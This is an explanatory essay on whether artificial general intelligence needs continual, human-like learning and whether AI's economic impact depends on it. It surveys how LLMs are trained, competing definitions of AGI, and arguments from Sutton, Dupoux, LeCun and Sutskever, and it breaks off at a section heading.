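# Does artificial general intelligence need human-like learning, and does economic impact depend on it?

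## What is in dispute, and how do machines and people learn?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though writers disagree about what exactly has to match. Part of the disagreement concerns learning. Developers train today's leading AI systems on enormous quantities of text and usually stop training them at release, whereas people keep learning throughout their lives. AI researchers, cognitive scientists and commentators dispute whether this difference keeps current systems from reaching AGI and whether it limits AI's economic impact.

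Employers often say that a new employee is not net productive until six months or more into the job, an example used in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. During those months the employee learns how the organisation fits together, whom to ask, and which mistakes keep coming back. A language model starts with more general knowledge than any new employee, but it begins every session with no memory of the last one. In June 2025 the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, gave an example from his own work in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025). He sometimes writes essays with a model, passage by passage. The first few paragraphs it suggests are bad, but after he rewrites one from scratch and shows it the result, its next suggestions are good. The model loses this improvement when the session ends. This is one user's experience,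 and most chat products can now keep notes between conversations, but the loss he describes follows from the way developers build these systems.

### How developers make a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that controls how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, defines learning as "the thing that happens when a model updates its weights". Engineers commonly use the word this way, but the definition is not neutral, for reasons explained below.

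Pretraining comes first and is by far the broadest stage. Software cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), the network predicts each next token from the ones before it, and the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the error smaller. For one well-known model, Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, this went on over 15 trillion tokens. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write down the general form of this kind of learning. Applied to text and slightly simplified, it is a search for the weights θ that minimise

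E [ L( f(x; θ), y ) ]

where x is the preceding text, y is the token that actually came next, f(x; θ) is the network's prediction, L is a penalty for predicting badly, and E is the average over the training data. Nothing in the expression selects the data. People do that, and Dupoux and his co-authors make a good deal of the fact.

After pretraining, a network can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, helps it do both. Developers usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge which answers are better and training adjusts the network's weights to make such answers more likely. Hübotter (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation*, credits this step with turning language models into ChatGPT in 2022, and a later step with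 producing "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

That later step is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In programming, for example, a developer gives a thousand parallel runs of the model identical copies of a piece of software with a feature missing. Each run tries to write the feature. Automatic tests score each attempt 1 or 0, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The average reward is therefore the share of attempts that pass, and training increases it. Each score carries little information, and Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares the method to learning chess when a player is told only whether each game was won, and not which moves won it. This is one reason the method needs so many attempts and works best where a task can restart from the same point thousands of times.

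These later stages may change less than their importance suggests. Ren (2026) reports in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* that setting fewer than 0.05% of a pretrained model's weights to zero, and changing no others, matched full fine-tuning under RLVR and two other training methods. The result comes from a single preprint of November 2026. If it holds up, a tiny adjustment can be enough to redirect what the model learned in pretraining.

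Once the developer releases the model, its weights stay the same, even when a user tells it that it did well. Dupoux and his co-authors write that deployed models learn "essentially nothing", and that AI companies have in effect outsourced learning to human experts, who collect the data, design the rewards and set the order of the training stages. When the world changes, the experts build a new version.

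Companies keep a model's weights fixed partly as a product decision and partly because of a technical difficulty. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI systems at IBM, gives the commercial reason in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*. He says that customers trust a product that works consistently, and that a model that kept changing might behave differently for each of them. If every conversation altered the weights, malicious users could also train the model to be racist, and well-meaning ones could gradually wipe out its earlier abilities, a failure that researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

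The exceptions so far are narrow. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, updates from use. It draws on more than 400 million requests a day to learn which suggestions programmers accept, but it does not learn the habits of each firm separately. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which a model edited some of its own weights and improved on a set of mathematics problems. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and nobody had yet replicated the work.

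### Adapting without a change to the weights

Patel's co-writer clearly picked something up during a session while its weights stayed fixed, which is called in-context learning. Training changes θ in the expression above, whereas in-context learning changes only x, the text the network is working from. If a corrected paragraph is added to x, the correction affects the predictions that follow. OpenAI first demonstrated the effect with GPT-3 in 2020, and developers have since competed to enlarge the context window, the amount of input a model can take into account at one time. Several models now accept between one and two million tokens, and two million is roughly the length of 25 novels.

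In-context learning is fast but uses a lot of memory. A single correction can be enough, where teaching the same lesson through training might take thousands of examples. Patel calculates in a podcast essay that each token in Llama 3's context window adds about 320 kilobytes of working memory, while the weights hold about 0.075 bits per training token, a ratio of around 35 million to one. The figure for the weights is their total size divided by the number of training tokens, which is a crude average because the network does not store its training text token by token. Still, the ratio illustrates the trade-off between keeping a detailed record of a little recent text and keeping a faint trace of a vast amount of older text.

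Most important for the dispute, nothing moves from the context into the weights when a session ends. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) notes that biological learning runs over seconds, hours, years and evolutionary ages, while an LLM has only two time scales, a long and expensive pretraining and a quick period of use that leaves the weights unchanged. (This omits the fine-tuning stages, which also end before release.) Products partly make up for this by saving notes in a separate database and copying the relevant ones into later sessions, but the notes leave out information. Patel found that a coding assistant would undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary of their earlier work had kept the change but not the reason for it.

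People can agree on how a product works and still disagree about whether it learns, because they define "continual learning" differently. Patel's podcast essay defines it as updating the weights from deployment, so notes and long contexts are only substitutes for it. Andrew Lampinen's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* starts from a wider definition, a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, without specifying where the improvement has to be stored.

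### What people do differently

Dupoux and his co-authors give the example of a toddler with a new toy. The child may poke at it to see what happens, copy another child, follow a parent's instructions, or stop and imagine what else the toy could do. The child switches among these activities without anyone arranging it. AI research has mostly split them into separate training methods, each with its own data and specialists.

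Most of the argument depends on four features of human learning. People learn from few examples. A child learning the saxophone blows, hears a squawk and adjusts, and needs far less material than goes into pretraining. People also learn continuously, often without intending to. Between six and twelve months of age, infants get better at telling apart the sounds of their native language and worse at telling apart those of other languages, just from what they hear around them.

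People also learn from the results of their own actions. Babies roll, crawl, stand and fall, and work out how to walk by trial and error rather than by imitating adults. And people transfer what they know to new situations. Lampinen gives the example of a mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts, learns the next one faster because of them, and may then understand the earlier ones better. He thinks language models are weakest at this kind of transfer. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, similarly said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

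Goodhart points out that human learning is slow and involves a great deal of repetition, and the recruit in the opening example needed six months. LLMs already have some features of human learning. In-context learning works from few examples, but its effects do not last. Pretraining has lasting effects but needs enormous amounts of data. RLVR learns from the network's own actions, though only on tasks that someone has prepared and can score automatically. No current product combines these features so that a handful of experiences at work leads to a lasting improvement that carries over to different work.

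Brains appear to manage the combination with at least two memory systems that learn at different speeds. The hippocampus, deep in the brain, records new experiences quickly, in patterns of activity that overlap relatively little, so a new memory does not disturb the rest. The neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, changes slowly and holds general knowledge. On a long-standing theory that Lampinen summarises, the hippocampus keeps an experience while the cortex gradually absorbs it, mixed with other experiences, and this mixing protects what the cortex already knows. Fellous and colleagues add that much of this consolidation happens during sleep. An LLM has rough counterparts in its weights, which change slowly during training, and its context, which fills quickly during use, but it has no routine process that moves material from one to the other. The analogy is also limited because, as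 Lampinen notes, biological learning mechanisms overlap across time scales from milliseconds to a lifetime, with no sharp boundary like the one engineers have drawn between context and weights.

### Three claims that need separating

Someone who says that AGI "needs" human-like learning may mean any of three things.

1. AGI includes human-like learning by definition. A machine without it would not be AGI, whatever else it could do.
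2. No system will reach human-level performance across the board without human-like learning.
3. AI will not have a large economic impact without human-like learning.

The first claim is about what a word means, so no experiment could refute it. Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency* comes close to making this claim when it says that the intelligence of a system unable to learn would be "by definition" narrow. The second is a prediction that a single machine could prove wrong. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* makes a strong version of it, arguing that no one can automate even one job by building in a fixed set of skills, because every job keeps requiring judgement and context that people acquire while doing it. The third is also a prediction, but it is hard to test until someone defines "large". In June 2025, Patel gave what he meant as a sceptical estimate, that less than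 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped that day. Even half that loss would be a very large economic event.

A person can accept one of these claims without accepting all three. Someone who holds the first but rejects the second would say that a machine might equal people at every task and still not count as AGI. Someone else can define AGI purely by performance and predict that only a machine that learns as people do will achieve it. The third claim is less independent, since a machine that matched people at all cognitive work would presumably transform the economy, and so anyone who holds the third has good reason to hold the second. But the second claim does not imply the third, because AI could fall well short of people in many respects and still take over a great deal of paid work.

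Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, holds this mixed position. He expects much from AI without continual learning, even though he helped establish continual learning as a research field, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Challenging AI to Learn Better*. In an interview with the University of Rochester, he describes the aim of AGI as systems that understand, reason and learn like humans. Yet in *Retiring “AGI”* he argues that the term now covers two goals. One is economic automation, which he says is already under way with systems that cannot learn from experience. The other is a human-like mind, which he thinks requires continual learning, some form of embodiment and an ability to think without producing words. He expects the first such minds by the mid-2030s and does not expect them to be LLMs.

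Kanan does see limits to the automation. He doubts that current kinds of systems could invent a new science or run a company with real vision, though he notes that few people do either. He argues from how the systems work and gives no measurements of their economic effect, so his argument shows that the mixed position is coherent but not that it is correct. Lampinen reaches a similar view on technical grounds. He considers continual learning very important but not obviously necessary for any particular goal, since a model that learns a new field less efficiently than a mathematician may still produce new results in it.

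Kanan's essay draws on both of the positions that recur in this debate. The capability view holds that whether a system is AGI, and what impact it has, depends on what it can do, however it learned. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, applies this view to the economy, saying that LLMs stuck near their current level, with no continual learning, would still have "a transformational impact". The learning view holds that general intelligence or large impact requires a system that learns as people do. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that "All learning is continual", and he regards even the phrase "continual learning" as a sign that the field has lost its way.

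## Is human-like learning part of what AGI means?

Whether AGI includes human-like learning depends on the definition. Most are either performance definitions, which set a standard for how well a system does tasks, or learning definitions, which set one for how well it gains abilities it did not start with. The two types overlap more than the dispute suggests, and hardly any definition of either type requires a machine to learn by the same mechanisms as a person.

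### Definitions by performance

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the best-known performance definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, it doesn't matter how a system acquired its abilities. The wording has some practical importance because OpenAI also promised in the Charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 put less emphasis on AGI, although OpenAI's *Our principles* still mentions working with "other AGI efforts".

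"Levels of AGI" (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, replaces the single threshold with a series of levels. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. Only people who have the relevant skill are included in the comparison, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. The levels are based on what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it to do so, because law or public opinion might keep a capable system out of use.

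"Levels of AGI" is one of the plainest statements of the capability view. Its first principle is to judge capabilities, not processes. Yet its third principle treats the ability to learn new tasks as a capability and a "key prerequisite" for generality, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use it might meet. The benchmark it sketches would keep adding new tasks for the same reason.

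Learning has been part of the concept of AGI from early on. Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in a paper about military technology. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was editing. In that book, AGI systems had to be able to "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when their makers built them. Morris and colleagues, however, credit Legg and Goertzel with defining AGI by performance, as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Legg co-authored both the Burnell and Morris papers at Google DeepMind, so even the person who popularised the term is not clearly committed to one definition.

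### Definitions by learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) rejects skill as a sign of intelligence in machines, because a developer can give a machine any level of skill at a given task by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. People find this hard to accept because skill is a sign of intelligence in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could probably learn other things well too. We can't conclude the same about a strong chess program, because its programmers may have done most of the learning.

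Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Slightly condensed, his formula is

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the skill level at which a task counts as solved, and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. C is a possible course of training that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time scores lower. Chollet measures skill as the average score that a frozen product of learning, which he calls a skill program, would get over all possible tests of the task.

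The other three quantities measure information. H(s) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs s, and H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when given t as input. S is the shortest program that solves the task at the required level.

*Priors*, P, are the share of S that the system already holds before training:

P = [ H(S) − H(S | starting system) ] / H(S)

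A chess program that comes with a library of opening moves has high priors for chess. Knowledge unrelated to a task hardly counts toward a system's priors for it.

*Experience*, E, is the total relevant and new information that the system receives over all training steps, divided by H(S). If a fast learner absorbs all it needs in ten steps and a slow one needs a hundred, the formula counts ten steps against the first and a hundred against the second.

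*Generalisation difficulty*, GD, is the share of S still missing after training has supplied its simplest lesson:

GD = H(S | simplest program that is perfect in training, starting system) / H(S)

Chollet gives the example of labelled points on a line. In training, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, so the rule "true if above zero" fits both. But the test point −0.1 is true, so the rule gets it wrong. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. When generalization difficulty (GD) is zero, the simplest rule that fits the training data is enough for the test.

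In an invented example, two learners each start with priors of 0.1 and reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, but one needs experience of 0.2 and the other 1.1. Leaving out the terms for value, skill and probability, the task adds 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2 to the first learner's score and 0.6 / (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5 to the second's. Anyone who tested only their final skill would rate them equal. A system that could already do the task before training would score close to zero however well it performed, because it would have nothing left to generalise to.

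When the formula is applied to language models, it is not obvious where the intelligence is. Chollet treats a procedure for building and training networks as an "intelligent system", and the finished network as a skill program. On that reading, the intelligence behind a released LLM belongs to the company's training operation, including its engineers, which is close to what Dupoux and his co-authors mean by outsourced learning. In-context learning makes this classification less clear. Chollet allows a skill program some working memory and some adaptation within its task, but a model that learns to solve an unfamiliar puzzle from its context looks more like a learner than a fixed product of training. His paper appeared the year before GPT-3, so it could not take this into account.

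The formula also can't be applied exactly to a real system, because no procedure can compute H for every input. As a usable substitute, Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that assume only the kinds of knowledge he thinks people are born with, such as the persistence of objects and simple counting. He does not claim to have found the "one true" definition of intelligence. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but not as the whole of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the puzzles may be too narrow a test, measuring aptitude for that type of puzzle. It also argues that some performance definitions are so loose that existing systems already meet them.

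*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". It scores systems on ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, and a system that reaches 100% is an AGI. The definition is framed in terms of performance, but one of the ten abilities is long-term memory storage, which the paper describes as the capability to continually learn new information. The tests for this ability include retelling the gist of a story, repeating a short sequence after a delay, and sticking to a user's correction later without a reminder.

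On this scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored 0% for memory storage. These results are from October 2025, before the current generation of models. The scale's weighting matters more than these scores, because a system that stored nothing could score at most 90%, even if it were perfect at everything else.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, considers even that too generous. A system that scores 90% for speed earns nine points towards AGI even if it retains nothing from one session to the next, and Reynolds questions whether such a system counts as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes averages that do not let strengths make up for gaps. In memory retrieval, for example, GPT-4 scored 67 for fluency and 0 for avoiding invented facts. The ordinary average is 33.5, while the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores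 before taking a root, is 0.1. The choice of average, which experiments cannot settle, therefore partly determines how far a lack of memory keeps a system from AGI.

Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also divide intelligence into ten faculties, and learning is one of them. They list six kinds that an AGI should be capable of:

- forming concepts;
- associating things that occur together;
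- learning from reward and punishment;
- learning by watching others;
- learning a skill through practice;
- learning language, including programming languages and ways of using tools.

They would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. In a footnote they add that robust behaviour calls for learning and retaining new skills over time, but they do not say how a system should do this. Even for memory, they want to measure how well a system keeps track of information, however it is stored, and they would test the whole product, including its built-in tools. A model that kept excellent notes in a database could presumably do well. They also admit that good tests of learning are still scarce, so this part of their framework is mostly a plan for now.

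### An office system that cannot learn

A system might do every task office workers do today, cheaply and to a high professional standard, but be unable to learn a task that did not exist when its developer trained it. If a firm switched to a new kind of accounting software, the system could not use it until the developer trained another version. Such a system would count as AGI under some definitions but not others.

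| Definition | What it measures | Verdict on the office system |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | AGI at release, if office work makes up enough of the total; less clearly so as work changes |
| Morris and colleagues | Performance on most cognitive tasks, including learning new ones | Expert or better at existing tasks, but without a prerequisite for generality |
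| Chollet | Efficiency in acquiring skill | Great skill, almost no intelligence |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten human abilities, equally weighted | Not AGI; at most 90% if it stores nothing new |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten faculties, compared with a sample of adults | Far below most people in learning, so short of human generality |

Only the Charter clearly counts the office system as AGI, and only on the day of release. The verdict from Morris and colleagues is less firm than it looks, because they don't say whether a system must pass the learning tasks or only a large majority of all tasks. If a majority is enough, the office system might qualify.

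It is doubtful, though, whether such a system could exist, because office work already includes learning. Accountants have to apply tax rules that came in last month, and a project manager has to find out how a new client likes to work. A system that does every office task can therefore learn, unless "every office task" excludes work like this, in which case the system does not do the whole of anyone's job. The families of definitions therefore differ less when they are applied to longer periods of work. A system with ready-made skills may produce the same work in an afternoon as one that can learn, but a demanding performance definition applied to a year in the same job becomes a test of learning, even if it doesn't mention learning.

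### Does it matter how the machine does it?

The standard argument for ignoring process goes back to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge questions a person and a machine in writing and tries to tell which is which. Turing wanted to replace the question of whether machines think with one about what they can do. Morris and colleagues reject the game as a test because people are easy to fool and language models already pass some versions of it. But they accept the reasoning behind it, that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks and matters more for its effects.

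People often make the same point with aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings. The comparison works well against anyone who thinks a machine must copy the brain. Fellous and colleagues, for example, suggest that general intelligence requires a body, and that having one may be what separates "actual" general intelligence from the "simulated" kind LLMs may already show. Part of their case is that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. But every known powered flier in 1800 flapped its wings, and flapping turned out not to be necessary for flight.

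The aeroplane analogy is a much weaker reply to the objection that a stock of fixed skills is not general intelligence. When people say that someone has a skill, they normally mean that the person can also cope when circumstances change. Suppose a program beats a professional at a strategy game in a five-game match. Over a hundred games in a month, the professional works out the patterns in its play and starts to win, while the program keeps playing as it did on the first day. The short match hid this difference because it ended before adaptation could matter. Holders of the learning view make the same criticism of benchmarks, whose questions stay fixed while real work changes. They think the office system can do only the work that someone has already prepared it for.

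A defender of the capability view has two good replies. One is to agree and add adaptation to the list of capabilities, as Morris and colleagues in effect do. The other is that the program need not adapt by itself if its developer releases an improved version every few weeks. Whether this second reply succeeds depends on whether the developer counts as part of the system. Chollet would credit the improvement to the engineers. A customer who only wants the work done may not care, as long as the updates arrive in time and cover the customer's own problems.

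How a system learns also matters as evidence about how it will perform in situations nobody has tested. Two methods can give the same answers over a familiar range and different answers outside it, so someone who knows how a system acquired a skill can better guess where that skill will fail. One can accept this and still define AGI by capability alone.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "it must be able to learn" and "it must learn as people do" as the same requirement. The weakest requirement is that a system can learn new tasks somehow, even if it needs a great deal of data. A middle position requires it to learn as quickly and lastingly as a person. The strongest requires it to learn by the mechanisms a brain uses. Chollet scores how quickly and efficiently a system learns and gives no credit for resembling a brain, although he wants machines and people to start from similar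 knowledge so that the comparison is fair. Hendrycks and colleagues score what a system retains, and distrust tests that it could pass by working around a missing ability. Reynolds goes further and says that current models use long contexts and outside databases to "fake" persistence. That label would be hard to justify if these substitutes worked as well as memory over months of varied work, but it is far from certain that they would.

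Even *Real AGI*, an online essay that includes continuous learning in its definition of AGI, allows machines to learn by different mechanisms from humans. It matches four kinds of human learning with machine versions: the context window for working memory, updates to the weights for general knowledge and habits, a searchable store of text for memories of events, and reinforcement learning after release for learning from reward. The author admits that the text store is a poor version of human memory for events. Understood this way, human-like learning is also a standard of performance, which a machine could meet without anything resembling a hippocampus. The capability view and the learning view can therefore both be right about what AGI means.

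### Dropping the word

In *Retiring “AGI”*, Christopher Kanan proposes replacing the term with separate names for two goals, economic automation and self-aware "synthetic minds". He predicts that serious researchers will stop saying "AGI" within a decade. His main reason for separating the goals is that they call for different technology and different rules. He compares them to a spreadsheet and an employee, which are both valuable but carry different obligations. He also denies that one will grow into the other, arguing that an LLM acts only when developers connect it to tools and give it permissions.

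Kanan's split clears up a real confusion, but its second category combines many traits. Besides continual learning, embodiment and wordless thought, his synthetic minds have lasting goals and a model of themselves. A system could have some of these traits without the others. For example, an accounting assistant might permanently learn each client's habits but have no goals of its own and no sense of self. It would fit neither category well, yet the dispute about learning on the job concerns this kind of system. Kanan also counts DeepMind among the companies that use "AGI" in the economic sense, which does not fit the framework of Burnell and colleagues, because that framework does not measure AGI by economically valuable work.

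Another option is to name AI for its effect on society. A commenter on *Real AGI* recommends Holden Karnofsky's term "transformative AI", arguing that AGI already has too many competing definitions. The term implies nothing about learning, but it also doesn't help predict which systems will transform society.

The definition of AGI determines which tests count, what would trigger a promise like the one in OpenAI's Charter, and what a forecaster is putting a date on, but not how much a system will change the economy. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are measuring "human-level AI" and that their score does not directly predict automation. Burnell and colleagues expect weakness in a faculty to hurt performance at real work, but they say researchers have yet to show this, and they recommend separate workplace trials to predict economic effects. OpenAI's definition is the exception, because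 a system must be able to do most economically valuable work to qualify. Even then, as Morris and colleagues point out, legal, ethical or social obstacles could keep such a system from producing that value.

Intelligence in Chollet's sense and economic effect also don't always go together. The office system scores almost nothing on his measure, yet it could take over a large amount of paid work before the work changed too much for it to handle. A machine that learned as efficiently as a gifted child would score very well, but if it also started out knowing as little as the child and was very expensive to run, it might earn nothing for years.

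## Why do some researchers think AGI needs human-like learning?

Most researchers who say AGI needs human-like learning are making a prediction, not defining AGI. They expect systems with fixed weights to do worse than people at some important kinds of work, however much training they get beforehand. Their four main arguments concern the size of the world, how animals combine different kinds of learning, how well people generalise, and the limits of imitation. Dwarkesh Patel has added a fifth, about tasks that nobody can practise thousands of times.

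### A world too big to learn in advance

Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. (An agent here is any system that perceives and acts.) They explain why in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, and their reasoning has four steps:

1. The world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents.
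2. An agent can therefore hold only a rough approximation of the world.
3. A rough approximation works well only for the part of the world it fits, and agents keep running into other parts.
4. So an agent that is to go on doing well has to keep adjusting its approximation, which means that it has to keep learning.

Sutton and Javed call the first step the big world hypothesis. Sutton gave the example of a conversation he had with his interviewers that day about investment. He cared what they were thinking, but nobody could have generated training data about that in advance. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Engineers could generate unlimited artificial flight data for it, but someone who understands echolocation would have to decide which data were good. Javed concludes that human expertise remains the bottleneck when using synthetic data, and Sutton calls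 relying on such data "a big mistake".

Building a bigger agent may not get around this argument. In a talk in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), Javed said that the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent "for many problems", which leaves open that a big enough agent would do for others. But *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Javed and Sutton doubt computing power will close the gap, partly because more of it also lets machines sense the world in finer detail, which gives them more to model. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* tries to make the limit independent of the agent's size. Earlier mathematical versions of the hypothesis imposed a cap on the agent, which looked arbitrary. This one treats the agent as part of its own environment, which limits it whatever its capacity.

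Huh and colleagues proposed a rival hypothesis in 2024, that AI models converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve. They named it the platonic representation hypothesis. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* suggests that if this hypothesis is right, an agent trained in a wide enough range of simulations could work in the real world with no further training. One of Sutton's interviewers said that the newer self-driving car companies had trained their systems mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that large teams of engineers must have built those simulations, found where they differed from real roads, and corrected them, probably several times. Sutton added that something unexpected will still happen once the car is driving.

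Javed's answer shows that somebody has to keep learning, but in his own example the engineers do it, so the argument doesn't show that the car has to. It also doesn't show that the adjustment has to happen in the weights rather than in the context window. When an interviewer raised in-context learning, Sutton answered that the weights never change, which restates his position more than it defends it. The third step leaves out how fast an approximation goes out of date. A street map greatly simplifies a city but stays useful for years. How much continual learning an agent needs depends on how quickly its own part of the world changes, and the big world hypothesis doesn't quantify that.

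### Observation, action and a controller

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik have a similar concern. Real life keeps changing and always contains rare cases that no training set covers, so they argue that larger training sets cannot fix the mismatch between training and use. Animals cope by learning from their current surroundings. To do the same, a machine would need to combine two kinds of learning, with a third component controlling both.

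*System A* learns by observing, as infants do when they tune in to the sounds of their native language. Infants also come to specialise in human faces this way, and by nine months they can no longer tell monkey faces apart. LLM pretraining is System A learning too. It relies on people to select the data, and it has difficulty telling causes from correlations because it never intervenes in anything.

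*System B* learns by acting and seeing what happens. It can find solutions that nobody has demonstrated, but it needs very many attempts and a clearly specified reward, and such rewards are rare in everyday life.

Each system can help with the other's weakness. System A can reduce raw images to a compact description that is easier to act on. In one experiment with Atari games, an agent that learned from such descriptions did as well as one given a hand-coded version of the game's state. System B can collect the data that System A most needs, for example by turning a head or picking up an object.

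*System M* controls which of them runs, and when. It monitors a few summary signals, such as how wrong recent predictions were, and opens or closes the connections between the other parts. In an LLM company, engineers do this work. Imitation shows why a machine might need to do it itself. A learner has to watch a skilled performer, work out which movements of its own, differently shaped body would have the same effect, try them, and then watch again. Robot makers often avoid the problem by having a person steer the robot's limbs by remote control, which limits how many skills they can add.

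Dupoux and his co-authors would look for all three systems at once, by a search that resembles evolution. Slightly simplified, the search looks for the starting specification φ that minimises

L(A₀ … A_K, B₀ … B_K)

where φ fixes the controller M and the newborn versions A₀ and B₀, and each later version comes from

(Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁) = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, environment)

Here φ corresponds to a genome, and L scores a whole lifetime, with lower scores being better. A and B change during that lifetime, while M stays the same. The search is difficult because it would need millions of data points, and an entire lifetime supplies only one. The three authors think fully autonomous learning systems of broad scope are "probably decades away".

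Dupoux and his co-authors say they start from the idea that autonomous learning is essential for reliable AI in the real world, so they assume it is necessary and do not establish that AGI needs such a design. They suggest that the lack of autonomous learning may explain some of the trouble companies have in deploying AI, but they report no test that separates this cause from others. Someone who holds the capability view could accept their whole diagram and still reply, as with the strategy-game program, that the developer can do the adapting. Software might one day do this work instead of engineers without becoming part of the model. The reply is less convincing for a home robot that has to cope immediately with an unfamiliar kitchen.

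LeCun's own dissatisfaction with LLMs goes beyond the lack of a controller. In 2022 he had already proposed a machine that learns a predictive model of the world by observation and uses it to plan. One concern he and his co-authors list is that today's research focuses too much on language and too little on reasoning about the physical world. Neither point is strictly about learning on the job, since a machine could have an excellent model of physical objects and still stop learning at release.

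### Why people generalise better

Ilya Sutskever begins with the puzzle that existing models pass very hard tests yet fail in ways no competent person would. He told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that when a user asks a model to fix a bug, it may introduce a second one, and when the user points that out, it may bring back the first.

He compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed with him that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate further variations. His argument, put formally, is this:

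1. People learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, without anyone scoring each attempt automatically.
2. These skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them specifically.
3. People must therefore have a better general method of learning, and not just more inherited knowledge.
4. Current models lack that method, and larger versions of them will not acquire it.

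If all this is right, human-level generality depends on new research into how machines learn. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever predicts that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do. He also says that a human being is not an AGI by the standard the term has come to suggest, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning to fill the gaps. He would instead aim for a superintelligence that resembles a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job.

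The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is open to question. Although evolution did not prepare anyone for algebra itself, it may have prepared people for language, spatial reasoning and following rules, and algebra may draw on all of them. Sutskever accepts that inherited knowledge probably explains much of human vision and movement. He also mentions that neurons may do more computation than people think, in which case part of the human advantage would come from hardware.

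He also gives another possible explanation for the puzzle. Developers choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, and he suspects that they do so with public benchmarks in mind. That would make models look better on tests than at work even if they generalised fairly well. He thinks poor generalisation and this choice of tasks together cause the gap, but the bug example can't show how much each contributes. He says he has opinions about the missing principle of learning but cannot discuss them freely, so outsiders can't assess that part of his case.

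The best reply to Sutskever is that the first student, though the worse learner, is good enough if somebody else pays for the practice. A person who spends 10,000 hours on one skill uses up years of a single career, whereas a developer trains a model once and every copy benefits. This reply fails for work in which no one can arrange the 10,000 hours of practice, and Patel's argument, below, is about that kind of work.

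### Copying a learner

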